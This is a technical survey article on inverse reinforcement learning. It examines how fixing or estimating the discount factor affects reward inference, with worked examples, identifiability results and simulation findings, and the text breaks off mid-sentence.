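# Variable discount factors in inverse reinforcement learning: does letting time preferences vary improve the inferred preferences?

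## Rewards, discounting and the inference of preferences from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers an agent's reward function from its observed behaviour. A reward function assigns each state or action a number representing how much the agent wants it. In ordinary reinforcement learning, by contrast, a programmer supplies the reward function and an algorithm searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, named two uses for IRL, which are learning a skill from someone who has it and finding out what a natural system is optimising. The observed agent, which may be a person, an animal or a program, is called the demonstrator, and its recorded behaviour is called the demonstrations.

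A demonstrator's behaviour depends on both its preferences and how much weight it gives to later outcomes. A patient who skips a tedious course of physiotherapy may care little about walking well again, or may care a great deal but discount the future steeply, and an observer can't tell which from the skipped sessions alone. Most IRL methods assume a value for the discount factor, the number that expresses this weight, before inferring the reward. A smaller body of work tries to infer the reward more accurately by also estimating the discount factor from behaviour, or by letting it vary between demonstrators, delays or situations.

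### States, policies and the discounted return

IRL takes its standard model of decision-making, the Markov decision process, from reinforcement learning. At each step, the demonstrator is in a state (such as a taxi being on a given stretch of road), takes an action (such as turning left) and receives a reward. The transition probabilities, also called the dynamics, give the chance of each next state based only on the current state and action. The demonstrator's policy gives the probability of each action in each state.

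The discount factor, written γ, lies between 0 and 1 and multiplies a reward once for every step of delay. Adding up the weighted rewards from time t onwards gives the return:

Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

An optimal policy maximises the expected return. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, require that either the discount factor γ is below 1 or the process has a last step, because otherwise the return can grow without limit. By a common rule of thumb, the effective horizon is 1/(1 − γ) steps, so γ = 0.5 corresponds to 2 steps and γ = 0.969 to about 32.

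A small change in γ can reverse a choice. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (Samiei, Precup and Masset, 2026) describes a fork whose left branch gives a reward of 10 immediately and whose right branch leads to a larger, delayed reward. The paper's figures correspond to a delayed reward of 200 that arrives four steps after the immediate one would have, so the right branch is worth 200γ⁴.

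| γ | Left branch (near reward) | Right branch (jackpot) | Better branch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.02 | left |
| 0.3 | 10 | 1.62 | left |
| 0.4 | 10 | 5.12 | left |
| 0.5 | 10 | 12.50 | right |
| 0.7 | 10 | 48.02 | right |
| 0.9 | 10 | 131.22 | right |

The two branches have equal discounted value at γ ≈ 0.47. An observer who knew both rewards could therefore tell from a single choice whether a demonstrator's discount factor was above or below 0.47.

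Some environments do not order demonstrators so neatly. In another fork from Samiei and colleagues, the left branch again pays 10, while the right branch pays 0, then 50, then −50. The right branch is worth 50γ − 50γ², which exceeds 10 only for γ between about 0.28 and 0.72. Very short-sighted demonstrators go left because they will not wait for the 50, and very far-sighted ones because they foresee the loss. A left turn is therefore consistent with two separate ranges of γ, even when the rewards are known.

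### Impatience, or the chance that the process continues

Economists usually treat the discount factor γ as a fact about the demonstrator. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) traces this view to Koopmans, who in 1960 derived the discount factor from conditions on preferences. One condition, stationarity, makes preferences depend on relative delays, not calendar dates. Another, impatience, is a preference for the earlier of two otherwise equal rewards. Together, the conditions imply exponential discounting, in which a reward d steps away has weight γ to the power d. Engineers often tune γ as a computational setting, with no claim about the demonstrator, because a value below 1 keeps infinite sums of rewards finite and makes standard algorithms converge.

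But γ can also describe the environment the demonstrator acts in, with 1 − γ as the probability that the interaction ends at the next step. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, also gives this interpretation, and Sevriukov, Barabanova and colleagues (2026) explain the construction in *Efficient Hypergradient Descent for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They add a terminal state that gives no reward and cannot be left. At every step, the process moves to that state with probability 1 − γ and otherwise continues as before. Rewards are then summed without discounting. A reward d steps away is received only if the process lasts d steps, which happens with probability γ to the power d, so the expected undiscounted sum equals the discounted return of the original process. At γ = 0.95, such a process lasts 20 steps on average.

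A perfectly patient demonstrator who faces a 5% risk of interruption at each step thus behaves exactly like one who faces no risk and discounts at 0.95. The two cannot be distinguished from choices in that one environment, and the distinction makes no difference to predicting more of the same choices. It matters when the inferred preferences are applied in another environment, because the demonstrator's impatience carries over and the original risk of interruption does not. *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (2021) accordingly treats a stopping probability as part of the environment's description, along with the falling value of money under inflation. It also cautions that a constant γ may misstate the risk where stopping depends on what the agent does or where it is.

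### From demonstrations to a reward

Standard IRL infers the reward from demonstrations, given the dynamics and, usually, γ. As Sevriukov and colleagues point out, the reward can then be used to work out a new policy when the dynamics or constraints are different. A policy copied directly from the behaviour is of little use once circumstances change.

The trouble is that too many rewards fit. If the reward is zero everywhere, every policy is optimal, so an all-zero reward explains any behaviour whatever. Ng and Russell called this degeneracy and dealt with it by linear programming, the maximisation of a linear quantity under linear constraints. The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, a 2018 introduction to their method, gives the central condition. Label the demonstrated action in each state as action 1, write P₁ and Pₐ for the transition matrices of action 1 and of an alternative a, and R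 for the list of rewards by state. The demonstrated policy is optimal exactly when, for every alternative a,

(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0.

The inverse matrix gives the discounted number of future visits to each state. Multiplied by R, it gives the value of starting from each state and following the demonstrator's policy. The condition therefore requires that no alternative action lead, on average, to more valuable next states. If the demonstrator goes right at the jackpot fork, the condition holds whenever the far reward is at least 1/γ⁴ times the near one, or about 1.5 times at γ = 0.9 and 16 times at γ = 0.5. Among the rewards that meet the condition, Ng and Russell chose the one that maximises the total gap in value between the demonstrated action and the next best, minus a penalty on the size of the rewards, with a cap on how large any reward can be. The penalty drives most rewards to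 zero, which leaves a simple explanation of the behaviour. For a given γ, the problem is linear in R and a computer can solve it quickly, but it is no longer linear if γ is also unknown.

Ng and Russell's condition assumes that the demonstrator always takes the best action. People do not always do so, and most later methods assume softmax choice, in which the probability of an action is proportional to the exponential of its value divided by a temperature. At the jackpot fork with γ = 0.5, the branches are worth 10 and 12.5. A softmax demonstrator with temperature 1 goes right about 92% of the time, and one with temperature 5 about 62%. How often a demonstrator errs is therefore evidence of how close the options are in value. But doubling every reward and the temperature together leaves the choice probabilities unchanged, so behaviour alone cannot determine the scale of the reward.

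Maximum entropy IRL is a family of methods that fit the reward by likelihood under a softmax model. It starts from *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008), which describes each path by its features, such as miles of motorway or the number of left turns, and takes the path's reward to be a weighted sum of them. The probability of a path is proportional to the exponential of its reward. Of all the distributions over paths that reproduce the demonstrators' average feature counts, this one has the highest entropy, meaning that it adds no preference beyond what the match requires. The fitting repeats three steps until the model's feature counts agree with the demonstrators'. A backward pass from the possible end points gives the probability of each action, a forward pass gives the expected number of visits to each state, and the weights move in proportion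 to the difference between the demonstrators' feature counts and the model's.

Ziebart and colleagues applied the softmax to whole paths rather than to each action's value. In their example, three routes are equally good and two of them share their first stretch of road. A softmax over paths gives each route a probability of one third. A softmax over actions gives the separate route one half and the other two one quarter each, because it divides the probability at the first junction. Ziebart and colleagues also add up the rewards along a path without discounting, which amounts to setting γ = 1. In maximum causal entropy IRL, the later version that Gleave and Toyer present, the return, the feature counts and the entropy are all discounted by a γ that the analyst supplies.

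### What can vary

Researchers use "variable discount factor", or phrases close to it, for models that differ a good deal in what they leave open.

The usual practice is to fix γ before fitting. The smallest change is to estimate it from the demonstrations together with the reward. The demonstrator still discounts exponentially, at the same rate in every state and at every delay, but the analyst no longer assumes a value for that rate.

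With several demonstrators, each can have its own constant discount factor. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons*, Yao, Pan and colleagues (2024) study experts who share one reward function and differ only in γ. One of their examples is the intensive care unit, where teams differ in how fast they take patients off ventilators. They take more aggressive weaning to imply a smaller discount factor, because it prioritises the immediate change in the patient's state. This interpretation depends heavily on the assumption of a shared reward, since two teams might also differ in what they want for the patient.

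A single demonstrator's discount rate can depend on the delay. Hyperbolic discounting gives a reward at delay d the weight 1/(1 + kd), which falls steeply at first and slowly later, so a preference between two rewards can reverse as they draw near. This curve can come from beliefs about risk rather than from taste. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022) derives it from the stopping-risk reading of γ, for an agent that believes the risk is constant but does not know how large it is. Averaging over a gamma-distributed belief about the risk gives a hyperbolic survival curve instead of an exponential one. A process that has already lasted a long time probably has a low risk of stopping, so further delay reduces a reward's weight by a smaller proportion. The analyst then has to estimate a curve rather than a single γ.

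Finally, foresight can change with the situation. Shao (2025), in *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, makes the discount factor a function of the state, so the weight on a later reward is the product of the factors of all the states passed on the way to it. Samiei and colleagues keep separate value estimates for several discount factors and train a small network to weight the estimates in each state. They did this because the best effective horizon in their grid worlds was 16 to 32 steps for gathering scattered items but 128 steps for a task with a large prize that disappears after a time limit. Both works concern agents whose reward is known. An IRL version has to infer both the changing foresight and the reward from the same choices, which is much harder.

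### What counts as better

A free γ can always fit the training demonstrations at least as well as a fixed one, because the fixed value is one of the candidates. Researchers therefore measure fit on held-out behaviour. Ziebart and colleagues did this with GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, fitting their model to a fifth of the usable trips and testing it on the other 7,403. The model's most likely route shared 78.8% of its distance with the route the driver took, against 77.3% for a softmax over actions and 72.4% for a model that predicted the fastest road. We can't tell from these predictive scores whether the model inferred the drivers' preferences correctly, because nobody has the true reward function to compare with the fitted one, and a quite different set of preferences that produced the same routes would score the same.

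The accuracy of an inferred γ has to be checked separately, against a true γ. In a recovery test, the researcher simulates a demonstrator with a known reward function and discount factor, then scores the method on how well it recovers them. Comparing reward functions takes some care. Gleave and Toyer note that some differences between them, such as a change of scale, never alter the optimal policy and can be ignored. Others do alter it, perhaps only in states that the demonstrator never visited. Good imitation does not rule out such errors. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) showed that their algorithm performs close to the expert by the expert's own reward function, even though it may never recover that function.

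A transfer test is meant to detect the errors in an inferred reward that matter when the reward is used. The researcher plans with the inferred reward in a changed environment and scores the resulting behaviour by the true reward. *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) similarly describes the promise of the reward-based approach as generalisation to states that the demonstrations do not cover.

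The fork shows how widely these measures can differ. Suppose a demonstrator has γ = 0.9 and values the near reward at 10 and the far one at 20. Four steps of delay reduce the far reward's value to 20 × 0.9⁴ ≈ 13.1. An analyst who fixes γ at 0.5 and holds the near reward at 10 will infer about 210 for the far one, because 210 × 0.5⁴ is also about 13.1. Under both models, a softmax demonstrator with temperature 1 goes right, towards the far reward, 96% of the time, so no number of held-out choices at this fork can distinguish them. Yet the analyst has overstated the far reward tenfold. If the far reward is moved one step further away, it is still worth 11.8 to the demonstrator, more than the near reward, but its value under the analyst's model is only 6.6, so an agent planning with that model would turn left.

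## Why the discount factor is usually fixed, and what a wrong value does

In the last fork example, the analyst who set γ at 0.5 overstated the far reward tenfold, yet predicted choices there as well as someone who knew the true values. Most IRL work still fixes γ in advance, partly for mathematical reasons and partly out of habit.

### Why analysts fix γ

In a task with no last step, the discount factor γ must be less than 1 to guarantee a finite return, but this requirement gives no reason to prefer 0.9 to 0.5.

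Fixing γ also makes the reward easier to fit. It keeps Ng and Russell's problem linear, and in maximum entropy IRL with deterministic dynamics it makes the log-likelihood a concave function of the reward weights, so a hill-climbing algorithm cannot get stuck at a local maximum below the global one. If γ is unknown, a larger reward can make up for a smaller γ, because a reward four steps away is multiplied by γ⁴ in the likelihood. Giwa and Lee (2021), in *Estimation of Discount Factor in a Model-Based Inverse Reinforcement Learning Framework*, fitted γ and the reward together and could not establish whether the likelihood is concave when some rewards are negative.

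Even when γ is known, demonstrations don't determine a unique reward function. Potential shaping takes any reward function, assigns each state s an arbitrary number Φ(s), and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. The γΦ(s′) added at one step cancels the Φ(s′) subtracted at the next, because the return discounts the next step by γ. In an endless task, shaping therefore changes the return of every path from a given starting state by the same amount, so optimal and softmax demonstrators behave as they did before.

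If the reward can depend freely on state and action, a good fit is no evidence that the discount factor γ is right. According to *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025), any policy that gives every action some probability has a maximum entropy explanation, and the analyst uses a normalisation rule to pick one reward from the many related by shaping. One reward that explains such a policy is the logarithm of the probability with which the demonstrator takes each action. At temperature 1, this reward makes the value of every state, including the entropy term, exactly zero. Future states then make no difference to any choice, so the reward reproduces the policy whatever γ the analyst assumes.

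Giwa and Lee report that reinforcement learning customarily uses a discount factor γ of 0.9 or above, and they list ten IRL works from 2000 to 2016 that took γ as known or chose it arbitrarily. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, used 0.99 for most of their simulated environments. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 makes later rewards count for much more, since a reward 20 steps away keeps 12% of its value at 0.9 and 82% at 0.99.

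Recent papers still fix the discount factor γ in advance. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (2025) sums rewards over a fixed number of steps without discounting, which amounts to γ = 1. The stopping-state construction in Sevriukov and colleagues' 2026 paper also needs a value for γ at the outset, because the stopping probability is 1 − γ. Skalse and Abate write in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) that researchers typically choose γ somewhat arbitrarily, and that it is often hard to tell afterwards which γ produced a given policy.

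How much a wrong discount factor matters depends on how the inferred reward will be used. A γ below the true value can improve imitation, but an analyst who wants to learn the preferences themselves needs an accurate reward.

### A five-state example

Giwa and Lee illustrate the danger with a demonstrator that starts in state S1 and can collect a reward of 1 in S4 or 10 in S5. They computed its optimal behaviour at γ = 0.35, then ran maximum entropy IRL on that behaviour with γ = 0.9.

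| State | True reward | Learned reward | Demonstrated action | Action under the learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | 0 | 0.1 | a4 | a2 |
| S2 | −8 | 0.5 | a3 | a3 |
| S3 | 0 | 5.0 | a5 | a5 |
| S4 | 1 | −0.1 | none | none |
| S5 | 10 | 9.9 | none | none |

The learned reward leads to a different action in S1, which Giwa and Lee attribute to the wrong discount factor. The action numbers appear to name the next state, so that a4 leads from S1 straight to S4, while a2 leads through S2 and S3 to S5. If so, we can check their explanation against the following discounted values for the two routes.

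| Reward function | γ | Route to S4 | Route through S2 and S3 to S5 | Better first action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0.35 | 0.35 | −2.37 | a4 |
| True | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.09 | a4 |
| True | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.97 | a2 |
| Learned | 0.35 | −0.04 | 1.21 | a2 |
| Learned | 0.9 | −0.09 | 11.72 | a2 |

At γ = 0.9, the true reward still leads the demonstrator to S4, so it explains the choice in S1 even under the wrong discount factor. The learned reward favours a2 at both values of γ and gives S4, the state the demonstrator chose, the lowest reward of the five. The wrong γ therefore did not force the wrong action, and at least part of the error comes from the fitting. The algorithm may have stopped too early, or it may have given too much weight to demonstrations starting in S2 and S3, which all end in S5.

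If the assumed discount factor is above about 0.949, the long route is optimal under the true rewards, so they no longer explain the behaviour. An analyst who assumed 0.99 could still correctly predict the choice of S4 in S1, but only by inferring the wrong rewards. With the other rewards held at their true values, the reward in S4 would have to exceed 1.8, when its true value is 1.

Giwa and Lee provide more direct evidence using Ng and Russell's linear programme. They changed only γ, keeping the demonstrations and the penalty on large rewards the same, and the learned reward varied considerably.

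### No guarantee, however small the error

Skalse and Abate asked what an analyst who assumes the wrong γ can be sure of, given unlimited data. In their framework, a behavioural model is a rule that turns a reward function into a policy, such as softmax choice at a particular γ. The analyst's model differs from the demonstrator's only in γ. The analyst observes the demonstrator's policy exactly and picks a reward that produces the same policy under the assumed model. Skalse and Abate call the analyst's model robust if every reward the analyst could pick this way is close enough to the true one.

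In the 2022 paper, "close enough" means having the same optimal policies in the environment where the demonstrations took place. Skalse and Abate prove that no model with a wrong γ is robust in this sense, under two main conditions. First, the model's predicted policy must stay the same under potential shaping with the model's own γ, which holds for optimal, softmax and maximum causal entropy demonstrators. Second, the choice of action must affect what happens next in at least one state of the environment.

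The proof assumes that any reward function is possible, so it can fail if the analyst can rule some out. Skalse and Abate give the example of a reward on only one transition, where a wrong γ is harmless because γ doesn't affect which policies are optimal. This exception doesn't cover the fork, which has rewards on two branches.

Requiring exactly the same optimal policies is strict, but a wrong γ also causes problems under a looser test. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) measures how differently two reward functions rank all possible policies. The distance is 0 if the rankings are identical, 1 if they are opposite and about 0.5 if they are nearly unrelated. A small distance also limits how much anyone can lose by optimising one reward in place of the other. Under the same two conditions, the paper proves that a model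 with the wrong γ can't guarantee any distance below 0.5, however close the assumed γ is to the real one and whichever discount factor the analyst uses to measure the distance. Skalse and Abate had supposed in 2022 that a nearly correct γ would give nearly correct policies.

Their explanation uses three states. From s₀, the demonstrator can go directly to s₂ or take a detour through s₁. Suppose the direct move pays 1, the first step of the detour pays 0 and the second pays 2. At a true γ of 0.9, the detour is worth 1.8. An analyst who assumes 0.91 can match that value in many ways:

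| Reward for s₀ to s₁ | Reward for s₁ to s₂ | Detour's value at the assumed γ of 0.91 | Detour's value at the true γ of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.978 | 1.80 | 1.78 |
| −91 | 101.978 | 1.80 | 0.78 |

Both rows reproduce the demonstrator's choices exactly under the analyst's assumption. At the true discount factor, however, the second row reverses the preference by making the detour worth less than the direct move. The two rows differ only by potential shaping at 0.91, and shaping at one discount factor does not cancel out at another. The remaining term is the difference between the two factors times the size of the shaping, so even a small difference in γ can have an arbitrarily large effect if the shaping is large enough.

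The reversal needed rewards about fifty times the true ones. A penalty on large rewards, such as Ng and Russell's, would rule out the second row, and the first row does no harm here. The theorem concerns the worst case over all rewards, where one bad pair is enough to defeat the guarantee. It doesn't estimate the typical error from using 0.91 for 0.9. Skalse and Abate acknowledge this and suggest that restricting the possible rewards, for example to simple ones, might restore some guarantee if the true reward is among them. But simplicity gives little protection against a large error in γ. The fork has only two rewards, both modest to begin with, and the analyst still got one of them wrong by a factor of ten.

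Hong, Bhatia and Dragan also studied misspecified models in 2022, assuming that a single reward function fits the data best. Skalse and Abate object that this assumption fails in most real problems. The disagreement matters because the three-state example depends on several rewards fitting the data equally well. If the demonstrator is softmax or maximum causal entropy and γ is correct, this does no harm in the original environment, because all of these rewards rank the policies in the same order. With a wrong γ, they can rank the policies differently, and the data can't be used to choose between them.

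Analysts also commonly fix the softmax temperature, but an error there does less harm. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that it only changes the scale of the inferred reward. The rescaled reward explains the demonstrator equally well in any environment, as long as the analyst's limits on reward size allow it. Rescaling cannot correct a wrong γ, because the reward needed to match the demonstrator changes with the delay. At the fork, the analyst who assumes 0.5 needs a far reward of about 210 when the extra delay is four steps and about 378 when it is five.

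Even with a correct γ, an inferred reward may not transfer to a new environment. Skalse and Abate's 2022 results show that a reward with the right optimal policies keeps them when the starting state changes, but that none of the standard models can guarantee this when the transition probabilities change, even if the analyst has specified everything correctly. An analyst also can't simply look up a person's γ, because published estimates of human discount rates cover a fairly wide range, as the 2024 paper notes.

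### Short-sighted demonstrators in simulation

The theorems don't establish how large the errors are in ordinary cases. Chan and colleagues measured them in simulation, because nobody has access to a real person's true reward function. They created each biased demonstrator by changing one part of the standard recursion for computing values, in which a state is worth the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state. Three of the changes affect foresight by lowering the demonstrator's γ, limiting its planning to h steps ahead, or making it discount hyperbolically. Other changes make it noisy, over-optimistic, loss-averse, overconfident about its control over events, or attentive only to the best moment of an experience.

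The first environments were 20 random decision processes with 10 states and two actions each. Three states carried rewards, each with four possible values, giving 64 candidate reward functions. The demonstrations ran for 3, 15 or 30 steps. Chan and colleagues calculated the exact probability of each candidate given the demonstrations and scored the result by log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the true reward, so lower scores are better.

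When the analyst knew the demonstrator's bias exactly and had 30 steps of data, every bias except loss aversion had at least one setting at which the analyst inferred the reward better than from a perfectly rational demonstrator. This comparison uses the best setting of each bias, so it doesn't show that biased demonstrators are more informative on average. The three largest improvements came from optimism, the illusion of control and moderate noise, rather than from short-sightedness.

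A biased demonstrator can be informative because its behaviour may vary more with its preferences than a rational demonstrator's does. In a grid world with a hole in the ice and two rewards, a rational demonstrator detours around the hole to the larger reward whether the smaller one is worth 1 or 0. A demonstrator that plans only five steps ahead takes the smaller reward only when it is worth 1, so an observer can infer that reward's value from the path.

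Chan and colleagues found the same effect in a driving simulation where a car merges between two others. The candidate rewards differed in which of four weights they gave to keeping to a target speed, and the analyst knew how many steps ahead the driver planned. The last two columns of the table come from a separate method, which finds the single best-fitting reward. Cosine similarity compares the direction of the inferred weights with that of the true ones and is 1 for a perfect match. Normalised return scores the driving that results from the inferred reward and is 1 for the best possible trajectory.

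| Steps planned ahead | Log loss | Cosine similarity | Normalised return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.690 | 0.999 | 0.939 |
| 5 | 0.824 | 0.940 | 0.981 |
| 7 | 1.383 | 0.350 | 0.856 |

Guessing among four equally likely rewards gives a log loss of 1.386, so the behavior of the driver with the longest horizon revealed almost nothing about its reward. A log loss of 0.690 corresponds to a probability of about one half on the true reward. With horizons of 3 and 5, a driver who cared enough about speed left the road to overtake, while with a horizon of 7 all four kinds of driver behaved alike. The best driving came from the horizon of 5, which did not give the most accurate weights. The results for the best-fitting reward need some caution, because Chan and colleagues started the search at the true weights and tested only one true reward.

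These gains require the right model of the bias. Chan and colleagues tested what happens without it by having the analyst treat every demonstrator as noisy but otherwise rational. In both the random environments and the driving task, this mistake harmed the inference more than differences between the biases did, and in some cases the analyst would have done better to ignore the demonstrations. In the grid world, for example, a demonstrator that plans no more than four steps ahead goes to the nearby reward because the larger, distant one is beyond its horizon. The analyst assumes that it considered both and concludes that the nearby reward can't be much smaller than the distant one.

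This comparison does not isolate the effect of a wrong γ. The simulated demonstrators with a low γ always took the best action by their own discounting, whereas the analyst's default model assumed demonstrators who had a higher γ and made random errors. Some of the loss may come from the assumption of random errors.

A further test, in which the analyst assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong strength, is closer to the question of whether to let γ vary. In many cases the analyst still inferred the reward much better than with the default model. An analyst who attributed a low γ to a demonstrator with a short planning horizon also did better than one who assumed noisy rationality, as did an analyst who made the opposite mistake. A rough allowance for impatience may therefore avoid much of the default model's error, although Chan and colleagues caution that learning more from a biased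 demonstrator than from a rational one still requires a precise model.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, still cite these 2021 experiments as the empirical confirmation that a wrong behavioural model can cause large errors in the inferred reward, and that a less wrong one reduces them. In all of the experiments, however, Chan and colleagues supplied the analyst's model of the bias. An analyst of real behaviour would have to estimate that model, often from the same choices used to infer the reward. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), cited by Skalse and Abate, showed a general form of this problem. If a learner infers both the reward and the behavioural model from the same behaviour, and prefers the simplest combination overall, there are always degenerate solutions that explain the behaviour but get the preferences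 wrong.

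## When choices reveal both the reward and the discount factor

An analyst can sometimes infer the discount factor instead of guessing it. If a demonstrator chooses between the same two rewards at several delays, the way its choices change with the delay can show how steeply it discounts.

### One choice at three delays

Suppose a demonstrator can take a small reward S now or commit itself to a large reward L that arrives after d steps. Under softmax choice with temperature 1, the log-odds of waiting (the logarithm of the probability of waiting divided by the probability of taking S) are

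γᵈL − S.

Let S = 1, L = 4 and γ = 0.5.

| Delay d | Present value of L | Log-odds of waiting | Probability of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 73.1% |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 50.0% |
| 3 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 37.8% |

With enough observations, an analyst can learn the last two columns. From delay 1 alone, the analyst learns only that γL − S = 1. If S is already known to be 1, then γL = 2, but many pairs of γ and L give that product. Fixing γ at 0.9 puts L at 2.22, little more than half its true value, and still predicts every further choice at delay 1 perfectly.

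If S is known, a second delay identifies both γ and L, because the present value of L halves between delays 1 and 2. If S is also unknown, two delays are not enough. An incorrect γ of 0.9, with L = 11.11 and S = 9, still gives the correct log-odds of 1 and 0 at those delays. The mismatch only appears at delay 3, where these values give log-odds of −0.9 instead of −0.5.

Log-odds at three successive delays are enough to determine S, L and γ. Increasing the delay from d to d + 1 changes the log-odds by −γᵈ(1 − γ)L, which does not depend on S, and each change is γ times the one before. Here the changes are −1 and −0.5, so γ = 0.5. The first change equals −γ(1 − γ)L, or −0.25L, so L = 4, and the log-odds at delay 1 then give S = 1. An unknown temperature would cancel out of the ratio between the changes, so the analyst could still recover γ, but would learn only the ratio of L to S, not their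 separate values.

Choices at the same three delays are also evidence against fixing γ at 0.9. The table gives the least-squares fits to the log-odds.

| Delay | True probability of waiting | γ = 0.9, S known to be 1 (L = 1.49) | γ = 0.9, S also fitted (L = 8.82, S = 7.00) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.1% | 58.4% | 71.8% |
| 2 | 50.0% | 55.1% | 53.5% |
| 3 | 37.8% | 52.1% | 36.0% |

When S is known, the fit is clearly poor, and about 50 choices at each delay would usually be enough to reject it. When S is estimated, the fitted probabilities are all within 3.5 percentage points of the true ones, even though the fitted L is more than twice its true value and the fitted S is seven times its true value. By a standard approximation, the analyst would then need roughly 1,100 choices at each delay for an 80% chance of rejecting γ = 0.9 at the 5% level. So γ can be identifiable, meaning that unlimited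 data would determine it, even when an ordinary data set barely constrains it.

Longer delays help a good deal because the present value of L approaches zero as d grows, so the log-odds level off at −S, which gives S almost directly. At a delay of 8 steps, the true demonstrator still waits 27% of the time, while the fitted model with γ = 0.9 predicts 4%.

### The value of the wait itself

The calculation assumes that nothing good or bad happens to the demonstrator during the wait. Without this assumption, other explanations fit the same choices exactly.

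| Account | γ | S | L | Reward for each step of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting is neutral | 0.5 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Waiting is unpleasant | 0.5 | −1 | 2 | −1 |
| Waiting becomes more unpleasant as L approaches | 0.9 | 1 | 4 | −0.4, then −0.8, then −1.6 |

In the last account, a wait of three steps incurs all three penalties, a wait of two steps the last two, and a wait of one step only the last. At delay 2, for example, waiting is worth −0.8 − 0.9 × 1.6 + 0.81 × 4 = 1, exactly as in the true account. A patient demonstrator who hates the final stretch of a wait behaves like an impatient one who doesn't mind waiting. Observing choices at more delays doesn't distinguish the two, because the analyst can always add a suitable penalty for each extra step.

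If the cost is the same at every step, γ can still be recovered. The log-odds are still a constant times γᵈ minus another constant, so the ratio of successive changes is still γ. The cost changes only L and S, shifting both by the same amount. The example needs a restriction on how the reward may vary with the delay. Economists call such assumptions exclusion restrictions.

### Why shaping works at only one discount factor

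The account with a constant penalty for waiting differs from the true one by potential shaping. The potential Φ is 2 in the starting state and every waiting state, and 0 in the state after either reward. At γ = 0.5, shaping adds 0.5 × 2 − 2 = −1 to every step of waiting and −2 to the step on which the demonstrator collects S or L. These additions turn the first row of the table into the second.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) introduced this transformation in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. They proved that, without further knowledge of the environment, this transformation and rescaling the reward are the only changes guaranteed to preserve the optimal policy. They wanted to help programmers add hints to a reward without changing what the agent ends up doing.

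As in the earlier three-state example, shaping at one discount factor does not cancel out at another. If someone shapes a reward at γ and an agent discounts the result at γ′, the shaping changes the agent's return along a path through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on by

−Φ(s₀) + (γ − γ′)[Φ(s₁) + γ′Φ(s₂) + γ′²Φ(s₃) + …].

Only the first term is the same for every path from s₀, so the other terms can change the agent's choices. Two accounts that agree perfectly about one demonstrator can therefore disagree about a more patient one with the same rewards.

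| Delay | Log-odds at γ = 0.5, either account | Log-odds at γ = 0.9, waiting neutral | Log-odds at γ = 0.9, waiting costs 1 a step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 2.60 | 1.80 |
| 2 | 0.00 | 2.24 | 0.72 |
| 3 | −0.50 | 1.92 | −0.25 |

At delay 3, the patient demonstrator waits 87% of the time if waiting is neutral and 44% of the time if it has a reward of −1 a step. An analyst who can observe such a demonstrator and knows both discount factors, 0.9 and 0.5, no longer needs the assumption about waiting. Let w be the reward on the last step before L arrives. At delay 1 the log-odds of waiting are w + γL − S, so subtracting the impatient demonstrator's log-odds from the patient one's leaves (0.9 − 0.5)L. If the log-odds are 2.60 for the patient demonstrator and 1.0 for the impatient one, the difference is 1.6 and L must be 4. At delay 2 the difference is 2.24, which equals 0.4w + 0.56L, so w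 = 0. The log-odds at delay 1 then give S = 1.

### Two demonstrators with known discount factors

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, proved a general version of this result. Their demonstrator maximises discounted reward plus a bonus for entropy, which leads to softmax choice at a temperature λ. They begin with how much a single policy π leaves open. Suppose π gives every action some probability, and choose any γ and any list of values v, one for each state. Exactly one reward function then makes π the demonstrator's best policy and v its values:

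R(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ P(s′|s, a)v(s′),

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′. Setting v to zero gives the reward described earlier, the logarithm of the policy's own probabilities. Any other v gives a reward that fits equally well. With n states and k actions, the reward function has nk entries, but the policy supplies only n(k − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state sum to 1. The n missing numbers are the values v.

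Changing v amounts to potential shaping, averaged over the possible next states. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) also allows the reward to depend on the next state. This adds another ambiguity, because an analyst can then move reward from one possible outcome of an action to another without affecting behaviour, as long as the action's expected reward stays the same. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) derives corresponding forms of shaping for non-exponential discounting.

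Now add a second demonstrator who has the same reward function but a different discount factor γ′, different transition probabilities P′, or both. Both policies must lead to the same R, which gives nk equations for the 2n unknown values. Cao and colleagues call the pair of decision problems value-distinguishing if

w(s) − γ Σ P(s′|s, a)w(s′) = w′(s) − γ′ Σ P′(s′|s, a)w′(s′) for every s and a

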